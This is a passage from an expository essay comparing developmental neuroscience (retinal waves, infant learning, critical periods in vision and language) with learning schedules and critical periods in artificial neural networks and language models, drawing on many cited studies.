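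According to *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, infants aged two to nine months respond to scenes in brain regions similar to those of adults before they can get around independently. These responses therefore do not seem to require experience of moving around, but they could still depend on visual experience, since the infants had already spent months looking at rooms.

### Practice before the senses work

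Brains are active before they have anything to sense. Cells in the developing retina fire in bursts that sweep across it in waves. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* reports that researchers have found these waves in animals including chicks, turtles, cats and rats. In mice, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*, they start shortly before birth and pass through three stages with different cellular mechanisms. The second stage lasts for roughly the first ten days of life, while the mouse's eyes are still closed. At about one wave a minute, that adds up to some 14,000 waves.

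The brain can use waves of activity in the retina to form a map of it, because neighbouring retinal cells fire together and distant ones fire at different times. If a neuron further along the visual pathway strengthens whichever connections are active when it fires, it ends up with inputs from one small patch of the retina. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes recordings from living mice in which waves in the retina produced matching waves in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brain.

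Waves may also prepare animals for specific features of the world. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that for a short period before mice open their eyes, the waves mostly travel in the direction the scene will move across the retina when the mouse runs forwards. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, neurons in the superior colliculus that detect the direction of motion developed abnormally. In *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus*, Teh, Sibille and colleagues (2023) used a model to argue that the same bias could help arrange neurons that detect edges at different angles.

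The mechanism is not settled, however. In *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, the retinas of mice that lacked the waves of the first week almost lost the ability to distinguish directions of horizontal motion, while growing up without vision made little difference. But the later waves in these mice still had their normal directional bias, so a missing bias can't explain the loss. Some maps may not need waves. *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* (Ringach, 2007) showed in a model that the maps in the primary visual cortex could follow from the arrangement of cells in the retina and a simple statistical rule for connecting them. The links between visual areas in people born without eyes, described earlier, can't depend on waves either.

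Spontaneous activity has structure even in brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells that have never been part of a body. Recordings in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* suggest that organoids have a few strong connections among many weak ones. In 2025 Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues reported that some neurons in organoids repeatedly fire in much the same order. They found similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cortical neurons that had been separated and grown in a dish, so the sequences seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself. The sequences show that the starting connections are not uniform. But because an organoid has no task to perform, researchers can't tell whether its sequences would be useful.

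Experiments with artificial networks can test whether such activity speeds up later learning. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, showed that a network trained on simulated waves develops units similar to some neurons in the primary visual cortex. This does not show that the network would learn anything else faster. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, mentioned earlier, tested a network on photographs after training it on waves. The training clearly helped the network recognise objects that had moved to a new position, but improved ordinary image classification only slightly. This is what we might expect, since waves contain moving shapes but no objects.

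A 2024 experiment by Jeonghwan Cheon, Sang Wan Lee and Se-Bum Paik gives clearer evidence that pretraining can speed up learning. Standard training sends the error signal backwards through the same weights that carry activity forwards. A brain has no obvious way to do this, because a synapse carries signals in one direction. A network can also learn if the error returns through separate, random connections, but it learns slowly at first because the forward weights have to adapt to the backward ones. Cheon and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random labels until the two sets of weights matched. These networks then learned real tasks much faster than networks without this pretraining, and about as fast as networks given standard training. Random data contain no facts about the world, so the pretraining improved only the ability to learn. Its effect resembles meta-learning,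 although it worked by changing the starting weights.

Results like these blur the line between innate and learned. A mouse that can detect motion when it first opens its eyes seems to have an innate skill, because it has no visual experience, but if its connections formed in response to retinal waves, it learned the skill. Its genome built the cells that produced the waves, so it inherited the source of the training signal rather than the connections. Byrnes would still count this as learning from scratch, although nothing the mouse learned this way came from the outside world.

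Skilled behaviour at birth is therefore weaker evidence for the pretraining comparison than it first appears. A genome doesn't need to specify useful connection strengths if it can specify a source of practice and a learning rule, which may take much less space. Part of what looks like w0 at birth would then be a product of L. Researchers can partly separate the two by raising animals in the dark, which removes visual experience, and by blocking the waves, which removes the practice. A skill that survives both is a better candidate for connections that the genome specifies directly.

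### Infancy as pretraining

*Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, by the neuroscientist Rhodri Cusack and colleagues, proposes that the human counterpart of pretraining comes after birth. The paper first argues that the human brain is relatively mature at birth. It cites a comparison of 271 events in brain development, such as the formation of neurons in a given region, across 18 mammal species. The events occur in much the same order in all of them, and human birth comes relatively late in the sequence, well after the point at which mice are born. In brain scans, the main long-distance connections of a newborn's brain already resemble an adult's. The paper therefore rejects the common view that babies are helpless because they are born too early, with immature brains, either because a pelvis adapted to upright walking limits the size of a baby's head or because a mother cannot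 supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy.

"Helpless infants are learning a foundation model" proposes that infants spend their helpless months learning to represent the world. Babies know too few words to learn from labels and can do too little to learn much from the results of their actions. But their senses take in plenty, and they could learn by predicting missing or future input, as language models do. This knowledge is not yet connected to speech or movement, so the baby looks helpless while it learns. Later skills such as walking and talking build on it. In machine learning, large networks gain more from pretraining than small ones. Simulated agents that first watch without acting also adapt more easily to new movement tasks than agents that practise one task from the start.

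If this is right, we should count a child's first year as training data. At the paper's estimated rates, a child sees about 1.3 million objects and hears about 12 million words in that year. A toddler who learns a new word from one or two examples is building on this experience, much as a pretrained model does when it learns from a few examples. But the paper also estimates that infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than foundation models, and lists the reason as an open question. Treating infancy as pretraining would therefore explain some of the speed of later learning, but we would still need evolution to explain why a year of looking and listening is enough.

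The categories that Cusack's laboratory found in two-month-olds fit the proposal if infants learned them by looking. But if two months is enough to learn them, learning to see does not explain why helplessness lasts a year. Cusack and his colleagues also acknowledge that macaques, which are helpless for a shorter time, seem to represent objects in much the same way as people. They expect the two species to differ in features that support specifically human skills, but researchers have not yet looked for these differences.

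The proposal also predicts that systems for classifying things and choosing actions, probably in the frontal lobes, develop mainly after the helpless period. Kosakowski and colleagues found responses to faces in the frontal lobes in their youngest group. This doesn't fit easily with a strict division into two stages, though a response doesn't show that the region is learning to choose actions. A more direct test would follow infants' brain activity over time. If the proposal is right, the activity should resemble that of networks trained without labels during the first year, and that of networks trained with labels later.

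Slow development of muscle control may be a simpler explanation of helplessness. If the cortex cannot yet direct movement, as Blumberg and Adolph argue, babies would be helpless whether or not they were learning anything. Learning to see doesn't require helplessness either, since a foal can do it while running beside its mother. The claim that helplessness helps learning would need evidence that acting early harms later learning, perhaps because an animal that must act at once learns only what its immediate tasks require. The simulated agents suggest that this can happen in machines. If it also happens in animals, species with longer helpless periods should learn a wider range of new tasks as adults, even when their brains are of similar size.

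## Critical periods in animals and people

The same experience can have a lasting effect at one age and almost none at another. Biologists call an age range a critical period if the effects of early experience are permanent, and a sensitive period if they are only larger than at other ages. If selection timed these periods to help animals learn, they belong to L and support the meta-learning comparison. If they are a side effect of how tissue grows, they do little to explain why people need so little data.

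### One closed eye

Doctors had long known that children born with cataracts often still saw badly after surgery. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied kittens to find out why. They sewed the lids of one eye shut, which lets light through but hides all shapes, and left the other eye open for comparison. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) reports that kittens raised this way for their first three months were blind in the closed eye, and that the damage seemed to lie in the visual cortex.

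In a normal cat, 84% of cells in the primary visual cortex respond to either eye. In kittens with one eye kept closed from birth for at least a month, over 98% of cells no longer responded to that eye, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. Closing both eyes did less damage, and more than half of the cells still responded to both. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for cells, because disuse alone would have harmed both groups equally.

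They then closed the eye at different ages. *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* (1970) reported that vulnerability begins suddenly in the fourth week, stays high until the sixth to eighth week and disappears around the end of the third month. That end date was too early. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) points out that it came from a single cat, which had a long time to recover with both eyes open before the researchers examined it. Later experiments, also on few animals, found that closing the eye still had effects at eight months but none at a year.

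Monkeys show most clearly how the rate of change falls with age. Before six weeks, closing one eye for a few days was enough to shift many cells to the open eye. Over the following months the same shift took weeks, and in the second year it took months. In the scheme's terms, this is close to a direct measurement of a learning rate η that declines with age. Reversal also depended on age. When Wiesel's group opened the closed eye and closed the other at three weeks, nearly all cells switched to the eye that had been closed first, but the same operation at one year changed nothing.

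| What can change | Animal | Approximate end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction of motion | Cat | 6 weeks |
| Preferred eye, in a higher visual area | Cat | 18 weeks |
| Preferred eye, in the primary visual cortex | Cat | 8 to 12 months |
| Preferred eye, in the primary visual cortex | Monkey | 18 to 24 months |
| Vulnerability to losing sight in one eye | Human | 5 to 10 years |

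The first and third rows can apply to the same cell. Nigel Daw and colleagues let kittens see movement in one direction through one eye, then switched both the eye and the direction. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that was open last but to the direction the kittens saw first, so the brain loses its plasticity in stages.

### How the period opens and closes

In the standard account, the critical period opens when inhibition matures. Most cortical cells excite one another, and a smaller group inhibits them by releasing the chemical GABA. Some of these inhibitory cells, the parvalbumin cells, mature late. When almost any input can make a neuron fire, the neuron can't favour input from the better eye. Once inhibition is strong enough, only well-timed input makes it fire.

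Takao Hensch and colleagues tested this account in *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex* (1998), using mice that lacked one of the enzymes that make GABA. Closing one eye did not change which eye these animals' cells preferred unless the researchers also gave them a benzodiazepine, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect. Hensch and Michela Fagiolini later found that the drug could open the critical period at any age in such mice and early in normal young mice, but did not reopen it in normal adults. The state of the circuit, not the animal's age, therefore seems to trigger the period.

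Other molecules close the period. As parvalbumin cells mature, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around them. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes some of its components as brakes that prevent connections from changing. When researchers removed the nets from adult rats, closing one eye again shifted which eye cortical cells preferred, according to *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods*. Mice also remain as changeable as juveniles if they lack a receptor called NgR1 in the cortex's main input layer. Young inhibitory cells transplanted into adult mice start a new critical period about 34 days later, when they reach the age at which the animal's own cells would have started one.

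Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, accept that the critical period closes but argue that it has no distinct start, because learning begins before the eyes open, with spontaneous activity in the retina, and continues without a break. At first, the eye on the opposite side of the head drives nearly all the cells in each half of the visual cortex, and the eye on the same side gains its share later. If researchers close the opposite eye in the first week of sight, its responses still mature fairly normally, but those of the open eye fail to grow. The usual measure is the balance between the eyes, which then looks like that of any immature cortex, so it misses the harm.

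They also give inhibition the opposite role. When an eye closes, parvalbumin cells lose input and inhibit neighbouring cells less. Connections then rearrange in favour of the open eye until excitation and inhibition balance again. On this account, a temporary loss of inhibition permits change, and mature inhibition makes the change last. The transplants fit both accounts, since new inhibitory cells may be just as easy to silence as young ones. The direct evidence that the open eye suffers in the first week is a good reason to doubt that the critical period opens suddenly, though much of it comes from mice. The dispute matters less for the comparison with machine learning, because both accounts include a learning rate that falls late in development, though they disagree about whether it starts at zero.

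### The order of areas and the slow pace of human neurons

Sensory areas of the human cortex generally mature before association areas, which combine information from several senses and support planning. In 1997 Peter Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar counted synapses in brains from people who had died at different ages. Synaptic density peaked at about three months in the auditory cortex, but only after 15 months in part of the prefrontal cortex. The brain finished removing surplus synapses by about age 12 in the auditory cortex and in mid-adolescence in the prefrontal area. An engineer might choose this order too, because later stages can learn more easily once their inputs have stopped changing.

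Learning may not follow the same order, however. In the cat, the higher visual area became resistant to eye closure months before the primary visual cortex. Mitchell and Maurer report another mismatch in people who had cataracts in infancy. Losing early sight in one eye does more harm to basic abilities such as sharpness, while losing it in both does more harm to complex ones, such as seeing a shape as a whole. This would make sense if one good eye can teach the higher areas what they need, even though it takes over the cells that the other eye requires. Gorzek and Trachtenberg reject the idea that critical periods pass through the cortex in waves. They think the whole cortex learns from the start and only certain connections in the primary sensory areas later become fixed.

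Human neurons mature much more slowly than those of other species. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, note that human cortical neurons transplanted into a mouse's brain take nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while mouse neurons take four weeks. Both develop in a mouse brain, so the timing must be set largely within the cells.

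Ciceri and colleagues found part of this clock by growing human neurons from stem cells. The cells that produce neurons carry chemical marks on the proteins that package their DNA. These marks keep the genes for mature functions inactive but ready to switch on, and fade slowly after a neuron forms. When the researchers blocked EZH2, an enzyme that adds such marks, for eight days before the neurons formed, the activity of maturation genes on day 35 resembled that of untreated cells on day 50. The treatment had only a mild effect on mouse neurons, which contain less of the enzyme's RNA. The pace is therefore set before a neuron has any experience, although the study measured the maturity of neurons in a dish, not learning.

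Early embryos develop two to three times faster in mice than in humans, but neurons mature about ten times faster, so some change must have slowed human neurons in particular. One candidate involves SRGAP2, a gene that helps synapses mature. Humans carry extra, partial copies of it that other living apes lack, and these copies interfere with the original and delay synapse maturation. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice with a human copy had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning to tell textures apart. This is some of the best evidence that a human-specific gene can improve learning, but it does not show that the delay was responsible, because the gene also changed the number of connections, which belongs to A.

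### Language

Language is the best-known human example, and the evidence for a critical period in it is more mixed. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) analysed results from about 670,000 people who took an online English grammar quiz and reported their age, when they had started learning English and where they had lived. The researchers needed such a large sample because any two of current age, starting age and years of practice determine the third.

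They fitted a model in which people learn grammar at a steady rate up to some age and more slowly after it. The best estimate for that age was 17.4 years, far later than most researchers had assumed. They also estimated that people keep improving for about 30 years, and that those who start after 10 to 12 rarely reach native level. A slowdown at 17.4 is compatible with this earlier limit because a person who starts at 14 has only about three years at the full rate.

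The participants were volunteers who each took the quiz only once, so the researchers had to infer how individuals learn by comparing different people. The drop at age 17.4 also falls close to the end of school, so it could reflect fewer lessons and less free time as well as a change in the brain. In 2021 Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the pattern depended on the type of learner, and that a steady decline described some groups better than a sharp drop.

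An earlier dispute also concerned the difference between a bend and a slope. If a critical period ends at a certain age, a graph of final skill against starting age should bend there. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, looked for this bend in two datasets that other researchers had presented as evidence for a critical period, and found that the predicted pattern did not hold consistently across languages. He concluded that a critical period doesn't govern second-language learning. His result doesn't rule out a sensitive period, in which the ability to learn could decline smoothly with age.

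Whether a late learner counts as native-like also depends on which native speakers set the standard. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares two groups of native speakers on the same test. The normal range began at 83% correct in the group that averaged 13.7 years of full-time education, and at 89% in the group that averaged 15.9 years. A late learner who scored 86% would count as native-like compared with the first group but not the second.

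First languages provide stronger evidence for a critical period. Almost every hearing child hears a language from birth, so *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* points out that researchers can test for such a period only in unusual cases, such as deaf children whose parents don't sign. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at school age. Those who had spoken a language before they became deaf did well on grammar, while those who had little early access to any language did badly, even after decades of signing. Early language seems to prepare people to learn any later language, as learning to learn would. But the group without much early language may also have missed much else that depends on conversation.

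A more open critical period doesn't always mean faster learning. In 1978 Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle followed English speakers who had moved to the Netherlands. Adolescents and adults learned Dutch faster than young children in the first few months, and the youngest children, aged three to five, scored lowest. In general, older learners are ahead at first, but younger ones eventually become more skilled. Teenagers are therefore more sample-efficient language learners than young children if sample efficiency means reaching a modest level with little experience.

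### Why selection might close a window

An animal that could always learn would seem to have an advantage over one that stops, so sensitive periods need an explanation. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* describes how researchers let selection act on different ways of developing, then check whether the one it favors is more changeable at some ages, rather than assuming a sensitive period.

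*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan in which a young animal lives in a world that is either safe or dangerous. A different body suits each world. The animal doesn't know which world it is in, but it inherits an estimate of the odds. At each step it can either sample a cue, which is sometimes wrong, or build part of one of the two bodies, so sampling leaves less time for growth. Its fitness depends on how well its finished body suits its world.

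A simplified case with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Childhood has ten steps, the two worlds are equally likely, and each cue is right 80% of the time. Each building step adds one point if it suits the world and subtracts one if it doesn't. The animal observes a fixed number of cues and then builds for the world that most of them indicate.

| Cues sampled first | Chance of choosing the right body | Steps left to build | Average score |
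|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 5 | 4.4 |

The fourth and fifth cues aren't worth the building time they take up. An animal does better, with an average of about 6.3, if it stops sampling once one kind of cue leads by two, or after five cues at most. Some animals stop after two cues and others after four or five, so individuals under the same rule have windows of different lengths. Once an animal has stopped sampling, new evidence can't change it. The window closes because sampling takes time away from building, even though nothing has worn out.

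The inherited odds matter as much as the cues. If 95% of ancestral worlds were dangerous, an animal that builds for danger from the first step scores 9 on average. Even after two contrary cues, danger would still be more likely than not, so sampling wastes time. Lange and Sprekeler reached the same conclusion for behaviour.

Sensitive periods can also come later in development. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, modeled cues that become more or less reliable with age. Late sensitive periods, such as in adolescence, evolved only when reliability increased. In the simplified case, if cues were no better than chance for the first five steps and 80% reliable afterwards, the best plan would be to wait and sample at step six. An adolescent may similarly be able to learn more than an infant about which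 adults to trust or compete with.

Their next model, in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (2022), let the environment change during development and let animals sample cues without penalty. Sensitive periods still evolved, but animals always kept some ability to change, which is useful when what they learned as infants may be out of date by adulthood.

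This contrast fits some of the evidence. Grammar, vocabulary and social rules can change when a person moves, and people can learn them at any age, if less well. The geometry of an animal's eyes stops changing when its head stops growing, and the window for vision closes more firmly. But the models leave out what may be the most important benefit of closing the window in the cortex, protecting what the animal has already learned. Wiesel's group closed one of a monkey's eyes for nine days in its first month. The monkey slowly regained the use of that eye, but four years later the eye's vision was still about half as sharp as the other's. An adult whose cortex remained so changeable could lose much of its sight after a swollen eyelid. Gorzek and Trachtenberg add that later areas build on signals from the primary ones, so a change in the primary areas would disturb all the later ones.

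### An inherited schedule or a by-product

Several findings suggest that evolution tuned the timing of critical periods. The periods for different properties of the same cells end at different times, which a general hardening of the tissue would not explain. Adult connections can still change when researchers remove the brakes, so the brain must use resources to keep them stable. Moving the period also seems to do harm. Gorzek and Trachtenberg cite experiments in which young mice received a drug or a growth factor that strengthened inhibition too early. These mice did not develop the normal set of neurons that combine complex input from both eyes. The treatments may have disrupted vision in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if the normal timing suits the learning that has to happen.

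Other findings suggest that critical periods are a by-product of other processes. Connections from the thalamus lose their ability to change as visual experience refines them, so learning may itself end the critical period. Energy use in neurons also varies with the pace of maturation across species, which could mean that a slow metabolism slows the rest of maturation. Artificial networks can also show critical periods, even though they have no cells to mature.

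Kittens kept in the dark from birth remain vulnerable to eye closure for longer than usual, which is evidence against a critical period that ends at a fixed age. But the end of the period could be a by-product of learning and still depend on an inherited schedule. A genome could specify a rule that makes connections harder to change as they settle, and selection could adjust how fast this happens in each cell type. Such a rule would be as much a part of L as a fixed schedule would.

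Vision therefore supports the meta-learning comparison, because its learning rates fall with age in an orderly way and missing experience leaves lasting deficits. The pretraining comparison fits less well, because kittens are born with cells that already respond to both eyes and lose that ability if they can't use one of them. However, nearly all the experiments measure what goes wrong when experience is missing, and few measure how much less experience an animal needs because its learning follows a schedule. To find out, researchers could raise mice without the brakes in normal visual conditions and count how many hours of sight they need to reach a given sharpness of vision. If they learned as quickly as ordinary mice and only forgot more easily, evolution's schedule would explain why early learning lasts, but not why it takes so little data.

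## Schedules and critical periods in artificial networks

Researchers can change the timing of a critical period in an artificial network without changing anything else, which is rarely possible in an animal's brain. The network's units also do not age, so a critical period ends either because someone programmed it to or because of what the network has already learned.

### Windows that nobody scheduled

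Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a childhood cataract in a neural network. They trained the network to sort small photographs into ten categories, but at first blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then switched to sharp photographs for another 160 passes through the data, as many as a normal network received. The network recovered if they removed the blur early, but if they left it in place beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times that of a normal network.

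They also blurred the photographs for 40 passes starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur began at around pass 30, while a normal network is still improving quickly, and late blurring did little or no harm. Kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similar pattern.

In the main experiment the learning rate fell by 3% with each pass. This decline does not fully explain why the window closed, because networks with a constant learning rate also had a critical period, although a longer one. In the scheme's terms, L included nothing designed to make these networks stop changing.

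To find an explanation, Achille and colleagues measured the network's Fisher information, which is how much its answers change when its weights change slightly. Fisher information rose steeply at the start of training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, which handle patterns of intermediate size. Blur destroys those patterns, so a network trained on blurred photographs relied on its upper layers instead. If the blur ended early, the middle layers regained much of their role, but after a long blur they never did.

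Other early disturbances did much less harm than blur. Networks that first saw photographs upside down, or with the category labels swapped, recovered fully. Random noise in place of photographs did some lasting harm. Noise contains no information about photographs, whereas blurred photographs train the network to ignore fine detail. Similarly, raising kittens in the dark prolongs their critical period.

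Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a mechanism by studying a network simple enough to analyse with equations. Its units only multiply and add. Two separate pathways, like two eyes, feed one output, and each is a chain of D layers. A pathway's strength s for a given feature is the product of the weights along its chain. If those weights are equal, training changes the strength at the rate

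ds/dt = D · s^(2 − 2/D) · (S − total)

S is the strength the task requires, and the total is the sum of the two pathways' strengths, so the last factor is the remaining error. Both pathways stop changing once the error reaches zero. With two or more layers, a stronger pathway also grows faster than a weaker one.

Suppose the task requires a total strength of 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. If both learn from the start, each ends at 5. The table shows what the equation gives if we block pathway B until pathway A reaches 5 and then let both learn.

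| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

In the deeper networks, B learns almost nothing after the block ends, although it has the same learning rate as A. Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where early blocks had lasting effects that grew with network depth and late blocks had almost none.

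Their networks also learned strong features before weak ones. When pathway B was blocked midway through training, it failed to acquire only those features that the network had not yet learned, so the critical periods for different features ended one after another. Staggered critical periods like those in the cat's visual cortex therefore don't require an inherited timetable.

The model also reproduces a finer detail of the animal experiments. In 1972 R. W. Guillery reported that if an animal has one eye closed and a small part of the open eye's retina damaged, the closed eye can still take over for the damaged patch. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway and permanently removed one feature from the other, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

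The finding that late blocks do no harm is less impressive, because it partly results from the design. During a block, the researchers adjusted the target so that the open pathway did not have to make up for the blocked one, whereas an animal with a closed eye loses that eye's signal. However, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a similar effect in ordinary image networks with two inputs, one of which was blurred at first. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the network's final performance, even though both inputs worked well by the end.

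A critical period in an animal is therefore not, by itself, evidence that natural selection set its timing. The molecular brakes on plasticity in the visual cortex are better evidence, because removing them should make little difference if learning alone had ended the critical period.

Kleinman and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to overcome poor early training. Their networks had to fill in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns from a sample of its entries, much as a film service predicts viewers' ratings. The final table combined five underlying patterns, but the networks trained first on a table that combined ten. With 2,000 known entries, networks that trained for a long time on the first table kept too many patterns and predicted badly. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the first table did no lasting harm. Starting with a table as simple as the final one, or simpler, also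 did no harm. Critical periods may therefore matter most to learners with little data, such as children, and mistimed experience can do harm even if nobody designed the timing.

### Starting small

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman thought that an immature start could improve learning. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), he trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language. In one sentence, "boys who chase dogs see girls", "see" has to agree with "boys", four words earlier. The network failed when it had to learn from the full language at once. It succeeded when Elman started with 10,000 simple sentences and then raised the share of complex ones to 100% in four steps.

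Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also kept the language the same and changed the learner. He erased the network's memory after every third or fourth word, then lengthened this span in stages until the memory was intact. The network succeeded again. He suggested that a child's limited memory might be necessary for learning language, which would make slow maturation a useful part of L.

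This claim was about whether the network could learn at all, not how little data it needed. The limited memory lengthened the first stage from 5 passes through the data to 12. If every later stage took 5 passes, the network with the growing memory needed 32 in total, compared with 25 for the one trained on the growing language.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. They trained 240 networks of the same kind on six versions of a similar language. Half started with simple sentences and the rest with a corpus in which 75% of the sentences were complex. Both groups made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. Starting with the complex sentences gave better results overall, and starting small was not better in any of the six versions. The advantage of the complex start was larger when the language was more like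 English, with relative clauses that gave clues about the noun they described.

Rohde and Plaut had to construct a language to find a case where starting small helped. Every sentence in it was complex, and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even whether a verb was singular or plural. Starting small cut the final error in this language from 0.105 to 0.064.

Elman's training settings may explain his result. When Rohde and Plaut used settings close to his, starting with complex sentences still gave a lower error than starting with simple ones (0.088 against 0.107). With better settings the error was 0.0042, about twenty times lower. Elman may have concluded that the network needed a simple start when it needed better starting weights and a lower learning rate.

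Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn relations between nearby words before distant ones anyway, so the training sentences don't have to be ordered from simple to complex. A network that sees only simple sentences can also develop representations that it later has to rebuild. Rohde and Plaut did not test Elman's growing memory in their main experiments, although their preliminary results did not favour it. The experiments used languages with only 26 symbols, so they are weak evidence about children either way, but they do remove the main computational support for the idea that children need a limited memory to learn grammar.

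### Poor eyesight as preparation

Newborns see blurry, low-contrast images with little colour, and their eyesight takes years to mature. Children who have cataracts removed late often find it hard to judge a face as a whole. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this is because they miss the blurry stage, as their eyesight is already fairly sharp when they begin to see, and not because they missed a critical period for faces, which is the usual explanation. Blur would force the cortex to combine information from a large part of the image, since no small part shows much.

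In one test, a convolutional network learned to recognise faces. When its training began with blurred images, its units responded to larger areas of the image, and it recognised faces better across a range of resolutions.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, reproduced the result and added a comparison missing from the original experiment, a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images throughout. It did better than the network that saw blurred images first, at every level of blur. They then trained one network for 500 passes through the mixture, and another for 250 passes through blurred images followed by 500 passes through the mixture. The second network ended up worse despite 50% more training. In these experiments, the benefit came from the variety of the images, and showing the blurred ones first made performance worse.

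However, the details of the schedule may matter. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) reduced the blur gradually, as happens in infants, and found that their network became better at recognising everyday categories.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They degraded a network's training images to match measurements of human sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision at successive ages from birth to 25. They then showed the network pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults name the shape about 96% of the time. Ordinary networks usually do so only 20% to 40% of the time, which suggests that they rely on texture.

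An ordinary network trained on 1.5 million photographs chose the shape 34% of the time and recognised 63.0% of normal test images. A network whose simulated eyesight matured by four months with each pass through the data chose the shape 70% of the time and recognised 65.0%. At two months per pass, the network chose the shape 83% of the time, but its recognition of normal images fell by 4.3 percentage points. At one month per pass, it chose the shape 90% of the time. This trade-off fits Achille and colleagues' finding that a long period of poor input reduces accuracy on sharp images.

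The schedule also made networks more robust. Lu and colleagues damaged the test images in 16 ways, including noise, blur, rain and compression. When the damage was severe, the network with the two-month schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one for most types and three to four times as accurate for poor image quality. Against one strong method of altering images to fool a network, it was 39% accurate and the ordinary network 11%. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater robustness to damaged images in networks that learned from unlabelled videos under infant-like limits on colour, sharpness and the flow of time.

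Lu and colleagues also tested whether order mattered by shuffling the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same range of image quality in random order. This network relied less on shape than one trained in age order. The result seems to contradict Katzhendler and Weinshall, possibly because they measured accuracy in recognising faces and scenes, while Lu and colleagues measured preference for shape. The order of the images might change which features a network relies on without making it more accurate.

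Blur accounted for little of the effect. When only sharpness matured, the network chose the shape 41% of the time, hardly more than the ordinary network. It chose the shape 73% of the time when only contrast sensitivity matured, and 85% when all three matured together. Lu and colleagues explain that faint signals mostly carry texture, so removing them leaves the outlines of objects. Earlier studies that varied only blur may therefore have tested a weak version of the infant's schedule.

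None of these gains shows that the network needed fewer images. Lu and colleagues compared networks trained on the same photographs, and the largest gain in ordinary accuracy they report for the full set is two percentage points. However, training the ordinary network on 1.5 million photographs instead of 280,000 raised its preference for shape only from 32% to 34%, while the slowest schedule reached 94% with the smaller set. If a task depends on recognizing shapes in noisy images, a learner with the schedule could need far less experience, but someone would have to train both networks on sets of different sizes to find out.

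A schedule like this would take little space in a genome. Lu and colleagues controlled it with three settings and tried 48 combinations, in effect a small outer-loop search. The experiments suggest why selection might have kept the blurry stage, but they cannot show that it did. Newborns may see poorly simply because their eyes and cortex are still growing.

### Second languages in language models

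Language models offer a similar test of the claim that people learn a second language less well after childhood. A model has no maturing brain, so if it learns a second language less well after a late start, the cause must be what it has already learned.

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) describes models that began training on a second language at different stages. Starting late did not make them worse at the second language, because what they had learned from the first carried over. Unlike most people who emigrate as adults, they tended to forget the first language once training on it stopped. Adding a penalty partway through training for changing the weights produced a critical period like the human one.

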